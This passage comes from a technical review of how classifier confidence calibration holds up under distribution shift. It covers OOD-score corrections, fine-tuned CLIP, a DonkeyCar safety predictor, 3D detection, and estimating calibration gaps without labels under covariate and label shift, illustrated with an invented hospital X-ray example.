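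Changes to training had a similar effect. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability slightly, from 1 to 0.975 in a two-class task at the strength used here. Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probabilities across classes. Without any later correction, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores, which don't show whether a model is over- or underconfident, so the margin is an interpretation of their results, though the repeated trade-off between familiar and shifted images fits it.

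The comparison also tested whether using an OOD score improves calibration. Energy-based calibration, which sets a separate temperature for each image from its energy score, did not differ significantly from temperature scaling when both had access to the same texture photographs. DAC, which raises the temperature as feature distance increases, helped considerably on mammograms, made some combinations worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on chest X-rays. These results are much less favourable than those from DAC's original tests, which mostly used artificially damaged images.

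Lowering all confidences thus did about as well as lowering them according to energy score, at least when measured by ECE over a whole test set. That measure can hide the main strength of an OOD score, because opposite errors on familiar and unfamiliar images can cancel out, as they did in the hospital group's audit.

Exposing ensembles of three networks to textures often made their calibration under shift worse, probably because averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence, and the textures then lowered it too far. Under shift, calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average, but calibrating the average was often better on familiar images.

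### Vision-language models

CLIP can classify an image by comparing the image's features with those of a phrase for each class. For such models, $a$ depends strongly on how developers turn these similarities into probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw CLIP similarities give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so the model is extremely underconfident even when it is right. With the scaling that developers normally apply, the original CLIP is often well calibrated, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that versions trained on the LAION-80M dataset were worse calibrated than standard classifiers.

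Fine-tuning gives a clearer test, because researchers can compare the classes used for tuning with those left out. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tested seven tuning methods on 11 datasets and found that the tuned models tended to be underconfident on the tuned classes (a positive gap) and overconfident on the new ones (a negative gap).

The starting point varied with the tuning method. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared two that adjust the text side of CLIP:

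| Tuning method | Tuned classes | New classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | Calibrated | Overconfident |
| KgCoOp | Underconfident | Calibrated |

KgCoOp keeps the text features close to those of the original CLIP, so confidence stays about the same. Tuning still raises accuracy on the tuned classes, which leaves the model underconfident there. CoOp lets the text features spread apart, and confidence rises even on new classes, where accuracy has not improved. The gap is lower on new classes in both rows, but CoOp is overconfident on those classes while KgCoOp is well calibrated.

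An indicator can be designed to measure the effect of tuning directly. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the original and tuned CLIP's logits for each image to rescale the tuned model's confidence. They report better calibration on both tuned and new classes across 11 collections and five tuning methods. Unlike a distance to the training images, this signal changes when the tuning method changes.

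Models that answer in sentences raise another difficulty because their confidence can be either a number they write or a probability they compute internally. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both now old models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared both kinds of confidence on degraded images and concluded that the internal probability carries information about errors that the written number lacks. Over- or underconfidence therefore has to be measured separately for each kind.

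### Reading a score for one model

Suppose the hospital group replaces the older invented model with the newer one but keeps its rule of lowering the confidence by 0.11 whenever the shift is 0.8. The rule was right for the older model, but the newer model has a gap of zero at that shift, so the rule makes it underconfident by 0.11. If the vendor later recalibrates the newer model on familiar X-rays, its gap at the same shift becomes −0.08, even though its predicted classes and feature distances don't change. The log therefore needs to record the versions of both the network and the calibration step.

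The analysts may not need new labels to measure the relation again. The radiologists labeled the X-rays, not the model's answers, so the analysts can run the new model on the stored audit sample and calculate its gap in each range of the indicator. For a pure recalibration, they only need to replace the logged confidences. Reusing the sample works as long as the developers didn't train or calibrate the new model on those X-rays and the sample contains enough unfamiliar ones to estimate the slope $b$. A gap measured only on familiar X-rays gives $a$ but not $b$.

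A monthly ECE is a poor substitute for these signed gaps. As the shift grows from 0 to 0.8, the newer model's ECE falls from 0.08 to zero, which looks like an improvement even though the model makes more mistakes. The signed gap by OOD score would show that the model is becoming less underconfident and could become overconfident if the shift grows further. But this assumes that the next unfamiliar X-rays resemble the ones in the audit. A slope measured on images from a grainy portable scanner may be wrong for a new disease with the same OOD score.

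## Does a relation learned under some conditions hold under others?

When a fifth hospital joins the group, the analysts have measured the relation between OOD score and calibration gap only at the other four. They can apply it to the new X-rays before anyone has labelled them, but it will be right only if X-rays with similar OOD scores have about the same calibration gap at the fifth hospital as at the others. Several teams have tested this kind of transfer by fitting a correction under some conditions and measuring calibration under others.

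### What has to stay the same

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states two assumptions under which a correction should transfer. The paper's predictor estimates whether a small car will stay safe, but the assumptions also apply to a classifier with confidence $\hat p$ and OOD score $s$. Let $c$ be the type of change, such as blur or a new scanner.

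1. **Monotonicity.** For every type of change, the score never falls as the change gets more severe.
2. **Approximate sufficiency.** Once the confidence and the score are known, the type of change makes almost no difference to the chance that the answer is right:
$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat p, s, c) \approx P(\text{right} \mid \hat p, s).$$

The estimate depends mostly on the second assumption. If it holds, a new hospital can change only how many X-rays fall into each cell, so the analysts can calculate the hospital's overall gap from each cell's old gap and new share of X-rays. The first assumption concerns severity, not diagnostic errors. Enlarging a hospital logo in the corner of the images, for example, could steadily raise the reconstruction error without changing any diagnosis.

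An invented case shows how the second assumption can fail. Some X-rays are blurred, and others come from a new scanner that records different shades of grey. All have a confidence of 0.90 and the same OOD score. Blur removes detail that the classifier needs, while the new shades leave that detail intact.

| Change | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Gap after a correction learned from blur |
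| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 |
| New scanner | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

A correction learned from blur lowers every confidence to 0.70, which makes the model badly underconfident on the new scanner. Fitting the correction on equal numbers of blurred and new-scanner images would give 0.79 and leave gaps of −0.09 and +0.09. More labels wouldn't help, because the confidence and the score don't distinguish the two groups. The analysts would need another input, such as the scanner field or a measure of sharpness.

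Transfer also requires the new hospital's scores to overlap with those in the audit. If the fifth hospital's scores are higher than any in the audit, the analysts have to extrapolate. Mao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Learning from several known conditions

Earlier researchers tried to get that overlap by calibrating on several conditions at once. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used two image collections, each showing the same objects in several styles, such as clip art, paintings and photographs. With Office-Home's four styles, they trained a classifier on one, calibrated it on two others and tested it on the fourth. With DomainNet's six, they trained on two, calibrated on three and tested on the last.

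Their cluster-level method sorts the calibration images into eight or nine groups with similar features and fits a temperature for each group. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest group. The method uses an image's position in the feature space, whereas an OOD score uses only how far away the image is. The table gives the average ECE on the test style.

| Images used to fit the temperature | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) |
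| --- | --- | --- |
| Training style only | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| Other styles, one temperature for all | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Other styles, one temperature per group | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Test style itself, with labels | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Most of the improvement came from having labelled images in more than one other style. Adjusting the temperature by group helped further on DomainNet but not on Office-Home.

Transfer worked best when the test style lay between the calibration styles. On Office-Home, a single temperature gave an ECE of 4.2% on art, which is intermediate in realism, and 10.0% on clip art, which is at one extreme. On realistic photographs, at the other extreme, it raised ECE from 4.9% to 7.5%, so a correction learned under other conditions can make calibration worse.

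Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for each image instead of choosing one from a list. They first fit a separate temperature $T_k$ in each known condition $k$. Then they fit a linear function of the features $h(x)$ to those temperatures,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(h(x_{i,k})^\top \theta - T_k\bigr)^2,$$

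and give a new image $x$ the temperature $h(x)^\top \hat\theta$. A hospital group could do the same with one temperature per hospital, and the software wouldn't need to know which hospital a new X-ray came from.

On damaged ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 4.55% under new conditions with this method, compared with 5.70% with ordinary temperature scaling. This test was fairly easy because the known conditions included the weakest and strongest versions of each kind of damage, and the new ones were the three strengths in between. A harder test used microscope images of cells from four known laboratory experiments and 14 new ones. The method reduced the ECE on the new experiments from 13.78% to 5.25%, although it achieved 2.85% on the known ones. On landmark photographs, where each condition was a different contributor, the ECE fell only from 10.75% to 9.76%.

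The method had lower ECE than temperature scaling in more than half of the new conditions in each collection and was slightly worse in the rest. The largest improvements came where temperature scaling did badly.

Yu and colleagues also give a bound that separates the reasons why transfer can fail. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the fitted correction and the best possible correction for a condition. Then, with high probability,

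$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k\, \varepsilon_k + \tfrac12\, d + \lambda + \text{sampling error}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ define a mixture of the known conditions that resembles the new condition as closely as possible. The term $d$ measures how much the inputs still differ between that mixture and the new condition. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any single correction could have on the mixture and the new condition.

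In the invented case, blur is the known condition and the scanner is the new one. Confidences and scores are identical under both, so $d$ is 0. The best corrected confidence is 0.70 for blur and 0.88 for the scanner, so the errors of any single value on the two conditions add up to at least 0.18, which is $\lambda$. A correction that is perfect for blur is therefore off by 0.18 on the scanner. Analysts can estimate $d$ from unlabelled images, but they need labels from the new condition to know $\lambda$.

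### From synthetic changes to a real car

Mao and colleagues had no such set of labelled conditions, so they created one by altering recorded drives. They used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, on an indoor track about 20 metres around. A network takes one camera image and outputs the probability that the car will still be safely close to the centre line $k$ frames later, for $k$ up to 50. During the experiment, an overhead camera measured the car's distance from the line to provide the true labels.

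The method gets its indicators from a second model, trained only on normal driving. This model has an autoencoder for the camera images and a network that predicts how the compressed images change as the car steers. The perception score $\rho$ starts from the autoencoder's average reconstruction error over the last 100 frames, $\rho_{\text{raw}}$, and rescales it:

$$\rho = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{raw}} - \mu}{2\sigma}\right),$$

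where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in normal driving, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Because it averages over 100 frames, $\rho$ is partly an OOD score and partly a drift signal.

The dynamics score $\delta$ is meant to detect faults in how the car moves. It is based on 12 numbers that summarize recent driving, including how often the steering reverses, how long it stays fixed, and how uncertain the second model is about its predictions. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from normal driving, rescaled in the same way.

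The correction uses both scores to set a temperature:

$$T = T_k \exp(w_\rho\,\rho + w_\delta\,\delta), \qquad \tilde p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(\bar p)}{T}\right), \qquad w_\rho, w_\delta \ge 0.$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the sigmoid is its inverse. The input $\bar p$ is the network's average output over the camera image and eight copies of it with slightly altered contrast, saturation and noise. If $T_k = 1$, $w_\rho = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a probability of 0.95 is unchanged when $\rho$ is 0 but falls to 0.86 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and to 0.75 when $\rho$ is 1.

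Clipping sets $\rho = 1$ for reconstruction errors both two and twenty standard deviations above normal. This prevents extreme temperatures, but it also gives fairly mild and very severe changes the same correction. The second assumption therefore has to hold across severities as well as types of change.

The team fitted the base temperatures $T_k$ on normal driving and the two weights on normal driving mixed with synthetic changes, including fog, frost, pixelation and mismatched steering records. They then tested the result on the moving car under four other changes, which were darkened images, blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands ("bias"), and processing delays with frozen frames ("latency"). The test contained 22,253 frames. The table gives the average ECE over the prediction horizons.

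| Method | Darkness | Blur | Bias | Latency | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| DAC | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and dynamics score | 0.225 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
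| Averaging and perception score | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Averaging and both scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

Mao and colleagues' main reported result is a reduction from 0.184 with DAC, the best existing method they tested, to 0.116 with their full method. This difference overstates what the scores contribute, because averaging over altered copies without the scores already gave 0.162. The comparison with DAC is also uneven, because they used a version of DAC with one feature layer and a fixed sensitivity to distance, while their own method learned its weights from the synthetic changes.

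The method without averaging is a fairer test of the scores. Its mean ECE was 0.142, compared with 0.218 for temperature scaling. So the relation learned from fog, frost and pixelation carried over to darkness and blur, at least well enough to remove about a third of the calibration error left after temperature scaling.

Mao and colleagues found that the dynamics score added almost nothing once the perception score was in use. Given one normal frame and one from a drive with disturbed steering, the perception score ranked them correctly 81% of the time, against 67% for the dynamics score. Image-based scores can detect steering faults, contrary to the common assumption the study tested, because a car with disturbed steering soon leaves its usual line and the camera then records views that are rare in normal driving.

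That result depends on the car's actions affecting its next images, which doesn't happen with an X-ray classifier. If the hospital revises its reading rules, the classifier's errors don't make later X-rays look more unusual, so an image-based score can't detect the problem from those X-rays either.

The experiment also covers just one car, one track and one prediction network. The significance tests use 20 pairs of results, but these come from four conditions, each with five random splits of the same calibration drives, so the evidence for transfer is based on only four cases. Even after correction, the calibration isn't good, with an ECE of 0.121 on held-out normal driving and about the same under the four changes. The weights can't be negative, so the method, like DAC, can't raise confidence as images become less familiar.

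### Deciding when a detection is correct

A test with more varied scenes uses 3D object detection, in which a network finds cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle and draws a box around each. Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A detector can produce dozens of boxes for one scene, and a box can belong to a real car but be half a metre off, so researchers need a rule for which boxes count as correct before they can compare confidence with accuracy.

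Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, follow the rule of nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. It matches boxes to real objects by the distance between their centres, with a threshold of 2 metres. The share of boxes that are correct, called precision, then replaces accuracy in the ECE formula. With $n$ boxes sorted by confidence into bins $D_b$, the detection expected calibration error is

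$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|D_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(D_b) - \mathrm{prec}(D_b)\bigr|.$$

Whether a detector counts as overconfident or underconfident can depend on the rule for matching its boxes to real objects. Suppose it produces 100 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.80, of which 70 lie within 2 metres of a real object and another 15 within 4 metres. The gap between accuracy and confidence is −0.10 with a 2-metre limit, which makes the detector overconfident, but +0.05 with a 4-metre limit, which makes it underconfident. Other researchers judge boxes by their overlap with the true box, but for an object as small as a traffic cone, a slight shift can leave no overlap.

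D-ECE also counts only the boxes a detector produces. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there is no confidence score for that pedestrian, and D-ECE doesn't change.

### A temperature for each object

An OOD score for a whole street scene would give every object in it the same value, although snow might hide a distant cyclist and leave a nearby truck clear. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead score each object. Their detectors use 900 object queries, feature vectors that each describe one possible object. For each class, the method estimates the density of the queries that matched a real object in the training scenes, and it treats a query in a low-density region as unfamiliar.

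Let $r(z)$ be the log-density of query $z$, rescaled so that 0 is average for the calibration scenes and positive values are more familiar. The temperature for that object is

$$T(z) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh(s\, r(z))\bigr].$$

The calibration scenes determine $T$ and the sensitivity $s$. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so with the chosen $\gamma = 0.2$ the temperature can't move more than 20% from $T$. If $T$ is 1.5, the temperature can range from 1.2 to 1.8, and the confidence of a box with a logit of 2 falls from 0.84 to 0.75 across that range. The bound limits both the damage when density is misleading and the benefit when a large correction is needed.

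The team also adapted two other calibration methods to use density. Platt scaling multiplies each logit by one fitted number and adds another, and the new version adjusts both numbers by density. For isotonic regression, they combined confidence and density into one input. They fitted all of these methods on ordinary scenes, so the methods had to learn how density relates to error from everyday variation, whereas the DonkeyCar method had examples of synthetic damage.

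One of the two tested detectors uses six cameras, and the other uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The table gives the D-ECE in percent under each simulated change, averaged over three severities, several confidence thresholds and the object classes. The first number in each pair is without density and the second is with it. The calibration methods have separate settings for each object class.

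| Sensor | Change | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Snow | 8.18 → 8.22 | 7.50 → 7.25 |
| Camera | Fog | 6.56 → 7.04 | 5.95 → 6.85 |
| Camera | Motion blur | 6.78 → 6.83 | 6.27 → 6.74 |
| Camera | Brightness | 9.55 → 9.78 | 9.14 → 8.71 |
| Camera | Darkness | 8.89 → 6.97 | 8.39 → 6.50 |
| Camera | Mean | 7.99 → 7.77 | 7.45 → 7.21 |
| LiDAR | Snow | 7.22 → 7.40 | 7.36 → 8.99 |
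| LiDAR | Fog | 6.49 → 6.30 | 6.36 → 7.04 |
| LiDAR | Motion blur | 4.57 → 4.41 | 4.70 → 4.89 |
| LiDAR | Fewer beams | 8.61 → 8.02 | 8.59 → 6.79 |
| LiDAR | Fewer points | 4.51 → 4.64 | 4.41 → 4.32 |
| LiDAR | Spatial misalignment | 10.82 → 9.89 | 11.04 → 9.35 |
| LiDAR | Mean | 7.04 → 6.78 | 7.08 → 6.90 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the density-aware methods as consistently better under shift. This is true of all four means, but density lowered the error in only 11 of the 22 individual comparisons. For the camera detector with Platt scaling, it helped only in darkness. Without that condition, the mean error would rise from 7.77% to 7.97%. This is roughly what one would expect if the second assumption fails and the same drop in density goes with a larger loss of precision in darkness than in fog.

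Density helped more consistently with temperature scaling, lowering the camera detector's calibration error under all five changes and the mean from 10.27% to 9.66%. Platt scaling without density was still better, at 7.99%. Fitting each object class separately helped much more than adding density. On the LiDAR detector under shift, it reduced the D-ECE of Platt scaling without density from 15.81% to 7.04%.

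The results were better for a real change of location. The team trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Using density reduced the D-ECE from 8.51% to 7.99% with temperature scaling, from 6.34% to 5.79% with Platt scaling, and from 5.14% to 3.65% with isotonic regression. This is encouraging for a hospital group that wants to add a site, but the test covered only one pair of cities and one detector.

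### Training for robustness without an indicator

All of these corrections depend on features or scores that mean the same thing in a new condition. Another approach is to train the classifier so that its confidence needs less correction. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that changes of condition mostly affect fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. They remove this detail from a random share of the training images, using the same kind of filtering as JPEG compression.

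Filtering alone tends to make the classifier underconfident on ordinary images. To prevent this, the method compares two gradients at each training step. One, $g$, comes from the classification loss on all the images, and the other, $c$, comes from a calibration loss on the unfiltered ones. If $g^\top c$ is negative, a step along $g$ would make calibration on ordinary images worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

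$$g' = g - \frac{g^\top c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c.$$

Since $g'^\top c = 0$, a small enough step leaves the calibration loss almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues report a 40% lower adaptive calibration error on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. This metric is like ECE but puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The method needs no images from the new hospital and no score during use, but it still assumes that the change mainly affects fine detail. A grainy scanner fits that assumption well, but a different exposure or a new disease may alter much more.

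This training also doesn't show where the classifier remains miscalibrated. Developers can still calibrate it afterwards, and analysts can cross-tabulate its confidences with an OOD score.

### Which changes the tests covered

The evidence for transfer is strongest where the new condition lies between known ones, as with intermediate severities or artistic styles. Results are mixed across different kinds of image damage. The perception score helped under all four changes on the DonkeyCar, while query density helped in some kinds of weather but not others. Only a few tests, on new laboratory experiments and a new city, suggest that corrections can also carry over to real changes of site.

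Most of these tests used images harder than the training images, so they provide little evidence about images that are unfamiliar but easy, such as those of young lungs from the student clinic.

None of the four studies of feature- or score-based corrections isolated a change in class frequencies, revised the labelling rules or added a new class. The second assumption can fail completely under any of these changes. At the screening clinic, for example, the classifier's "diseased" answers became badly overconfident even though the scores of individual X-rays did not change.

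With data from the four original hospitals, the analysts can partly check whether the relation transfers by fitting it on three and testing it on the fourth. If it fails there, they have no reason to trust it at the fifth. If it holds, the test has covered only the differences among those four hospitals, and the fifth may differ in other ways.

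## What unlabelled data can and cannot show

Until radiologists label X-rays from the fifth hospital, the analysts have its images, confidences and OOD scores but no true classes. Some commercial monitoring software estimates accuracy from data like this. If such an estimate were good enough, subtracting mean confidence from it would give the calibration gap without labelling.

### Confidence can't check itself

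The simplest method uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, so the estimated gap between accuracy and confidence is zero for any model and any images. Suppose the mean confidence on a cell of X-rays is 0.80. The true gap is −0.20 if the model is right on 60% of them and +0.15 if it is right on 95%, but the estimated gap is 0 in both cases.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new images. Their argument amounts to

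$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{right} \mid \hat p)\bigr] = P(\text{right}).$$

The first equality is the definition of calibration. If it doesn't hold, the estimate is off by mean confidence minus accuracy. This error is the calibration gap with its sign reversed, which is what the analysts want to find.

Kivimäki and colleagues also derive a confidence interval by treating each prediction as a coin toss with its own probability of being correct. For 500 predictions with confidence 0.80, the 95% interval is about 0.765 to 0.835. For 50,000, it is about 0.797 to 0.803. The true accuracy of 0.60 is outside both intervals, and adding more images only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

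A variant called difference of confidences starts from accuracy on labelled reference images and adds the change in mean confidence. If $g_S$ is the gap on the reference images, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{acc}_S + (\mathrm{conf}_T - \mathrm{conf}_S) = \mathrm{conf}_T + g_S.$$

This method assumes that the old gap still holds. For the invented classifier whose gap went from +0.08 on familiar X-rays to −0.04 under severe shift, it would still give +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the method can beat mean confidence only if an existing gap grows in the same direction. The formula implies a slightly weaker condition. The method's error is $|g_S - g_T|$ and that of mean confidence is $|g_T|$, so the method is closer whenever the new gap $g_T$ has the same sign as the old gap $g_S$ and is more than half its size.

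### The same images with two error rates

Even a better estimator of accuracy would need an assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can determine the accuracy of every possible classifier on new images unless the available data and assumptions leave only one relation between image and label. Suppose two relations fit the data but differ in how often some kind of image shows disease. A classifier that answers "diseased" on exactly those images has a different accuracy under each relation, and the data can't show which accuracy is correct.

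In a simplified example, a classifier answers "diseased" when an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and "healthy" when it is clear. The home hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, half of them diseased. Of the 600 with a shadow, 450 are diseased, and of the 400 clear ones, 350 are healthy. The classifier's confidence matches these proportions, at 0.75 for X-rays with a shadow and 0.875 for clear ones, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy is 0.80.

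At the fifth hospital, 360 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays have a shadow. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Shadow, diseased | Shadow, healthy | Clear, diseased | Clear, healthy | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | 270 | 90 | 80 | 560 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Label shift | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 0.72 | −0.11 |

Under covariate shift, three quarters of X-rays with a shadow still come from patients with disease, but shadows have become rarer. Under label shift, disease has fallen from 50% of patients to 10%, while 90% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones still have a shadow. The calibration gap on X-rays with a shadow is 0 in the first case and −0.50 in the second. In both cases 36% of X-rays have a shadow, so a million more unlabelled X-rays would make that estimate more precise but would not show which shift had occurred.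 If the relation between image and label can change in any way, as it might under revised reading rules, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

The two accuracies can also coincide. Suppose the classifier got 80% of both diseased and healthy patients right at the home hospital, always with a confidence of 0.80. Its accuracy would be 0.80 under either explanation. Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier in their own two-class example, but a classifier that is equally accurate on both classes is an exception there too. The hospital classifier's gaps by answer would still differ between the two explanations. Under covariate shift, both gaps would be 0. Under label shift, if disease fell to 10% of patients, they would be −0.49 on "diseased" and +0.17 on "no finding", as at the screening clinic.

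Unlabelled images can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the share of X-rays with a shadow in the simplified task must lie between 30%, if every patient is healthy, and 90%, if every patient is diseased, so a share of 20% would need another explanation. But no share can rule out covariate shift, because the home hospital had X-rays both with and without a shadow.

### Reweighting the audit under covariate shift

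Suppose the analysts have outside reasons to believe in covariate shift. The fifth hospital might use the same reading rules and differ mainly in having more portable scanners. They can then give each audited X-ray a weight $w_i = p_T(x_i)/p_S(x_i)$, the density of such X-rays at the fifth hospital divided by their density in the audit. With residuals $r_i$ (correctness minus confidence, as before), the estimated gap is

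$$\hat g_T = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This uses the identity that lets multicalibration protect against changes of mix, but applies it to a finite sample. When all X-rays in a cell have the same weight, it reduces to multiplying each cell's old gap by the cell's new share.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses the same weights to refit a calibration method for the new images. Its synthetic example shows why refitting can be necessary even if the relationship between image and label stays the same. After ordinary calibration, among points with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of the reference points were positive, but nearly all of the new points were. The classifier gave the same probability to points with quite different chances of being positive, and the shift changed how common each kind was.

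The densities of X-rays are unknown, so the analysts have to estimate the ratio. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, train a second classifier to tell reference images from new ones. With equal numbers of both, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{reference} \mid x)}.$$

An X-ray that the second classifier rates as 75% likely to be new gets a weight of 3. At 99% the weight is 99, and at 99.5% it is 199, so half a percentage point doubles the weight. Wang and colleagues show that if no true weight exceeds $M$, the squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times the squared error of the second classifier's probabilities. That factor is 256 for $M = 3$ and 100 million for $M = 99$. Actual errors may be much smaller than this bound, but the method can quickly become unreliable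 as the two sets become less alike.

The estimate can be unstable even when the weights are known exactly. Suppose an audit of 1,000 X-rays contains only ten from portable scanners, while half of the fifth hospital's X-rays come from portable scanners. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and each of the others gets about 0.5. If the model was right on six of the ten and on 80% of the others, its estimated accuracy at the fifth hospital is 0.70. One more right answer among the ten would raise this to 0.75. If the audit had only one portable-scanner X-ray, the estimate would be either 0.40 or 0.90, depending on whether the model was right on that X-ray. If it had none, the weight for portable-scanner X-rays would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

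Several methods reduce this instability by limiting the weights. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a relative density ratio, which for images alone is

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{\alpha\, p_T(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_S(x)}$$

and can't exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of a portable-scanner X-ray drops from 50 to about 8.5, and one changed label moves the estimate by 1.4 percentage points instead of 5. But the estimated accuracy is now 0.77, because the portable scanner counts for 14% of the total instead of half. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) makes a similar trade when fitting regression models. It raises the ratios to several powers between 0 and 1 and averages the resulting models. Neither method adds information about the portable scanner, which only more labelled X-rays from it can provide.

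Pampari and Ermon recommend computing the ratio from features that make the two sets of images more similar, which lowers the largest weights. But if those features don't capture the difference between scanners, and the classifier's errors depend on the scanner, the estimate will be wrong even though the weights are stable.

The covariate-shift assumption can be false even when the overlap is large. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on performance estimation relies on strong assumptions about where the change comes from, and considers settings where the population changes and data-quality problems appear at the same time. An example would be a hospital with older patients and a faulty detector.

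### Calibration error under label shift

If the analysts instead have reason to believe in label shift, they can reweight the labelled X-rays by class. In the simplified task:

1. On the labelled X-rays, the classifier answers "diseased" for 90% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones.
2. At the fifth hospital it answers "diseased" for 36% of patients. If a share $\pi$ of them is diseased, then $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.36$, so $\pi = 0.10$.
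3. The share of diseased patients went from 0.5 to 0.1, so each diseased X-ray gets a weight of 0.2. Each healthy one gets $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use such weights to estimate how often each class occurs among new images with similar predictions. Let $\omega_c$ be the weight of class $c$. For a bin $B$ of similar predictions, $n$ labelled images and $m$ new ones, the estimated frequency is

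$$\hat q_c(B) = \frac{\omega_c \cdot \tfrac1n\,\#\{\text{labelled images of class } c \text{ in } B\}}{\tfrac1m\,\#\{\text{new images in } B\}}.$$

For X-rays with a shadow, this gives a probability of $(0.2 \times 0.45)/0.36 = 0.25$ for "diseased", while the model predicts 0.75. The published estimator averages the absolute values of such differences, but the analysts could keep the sign, which here shows that the model is overconfident by 0.50.

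Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals, after resampling the test images so that 20 species were equally common. The table gives the calibration error multiplied by 100. This error is calculated by comparing the probability of every class with that class's frequency, so its values aren't comparable to the ECE of a model's predicted answers.

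| Network | Before the shift | After, measured with labels | After, estimated without labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| ViT-Large, higher resolution | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Swin-Large | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

The method correctly detected that calibration had worsened in all four networks, but overestimated the new error each time. For the first ViT-Large, the estimate was nearly as far from the measured value as the old error (0.30 against 0.33). On a ten-class task, the estimate for one ResNet was further from the measured value than the old error. Most other estimates were closer, including those for ImageNet networks, where estimated and measured errors agreed to three decimal places.

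These tests created label shift by resampling classes, so the method's main assumption was true or nearly true by design. The method also needs enough labelled examples of every class and doesn't allow for new classes. Popordanoska and colleagues found the weights unreliable with fewer than 20 images per class. If the fifth hospital's change were a covariate shift, applying the label-shift method to the simplified task would give an overall gap of −0.11 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

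### Estimating accuracy with a threshold

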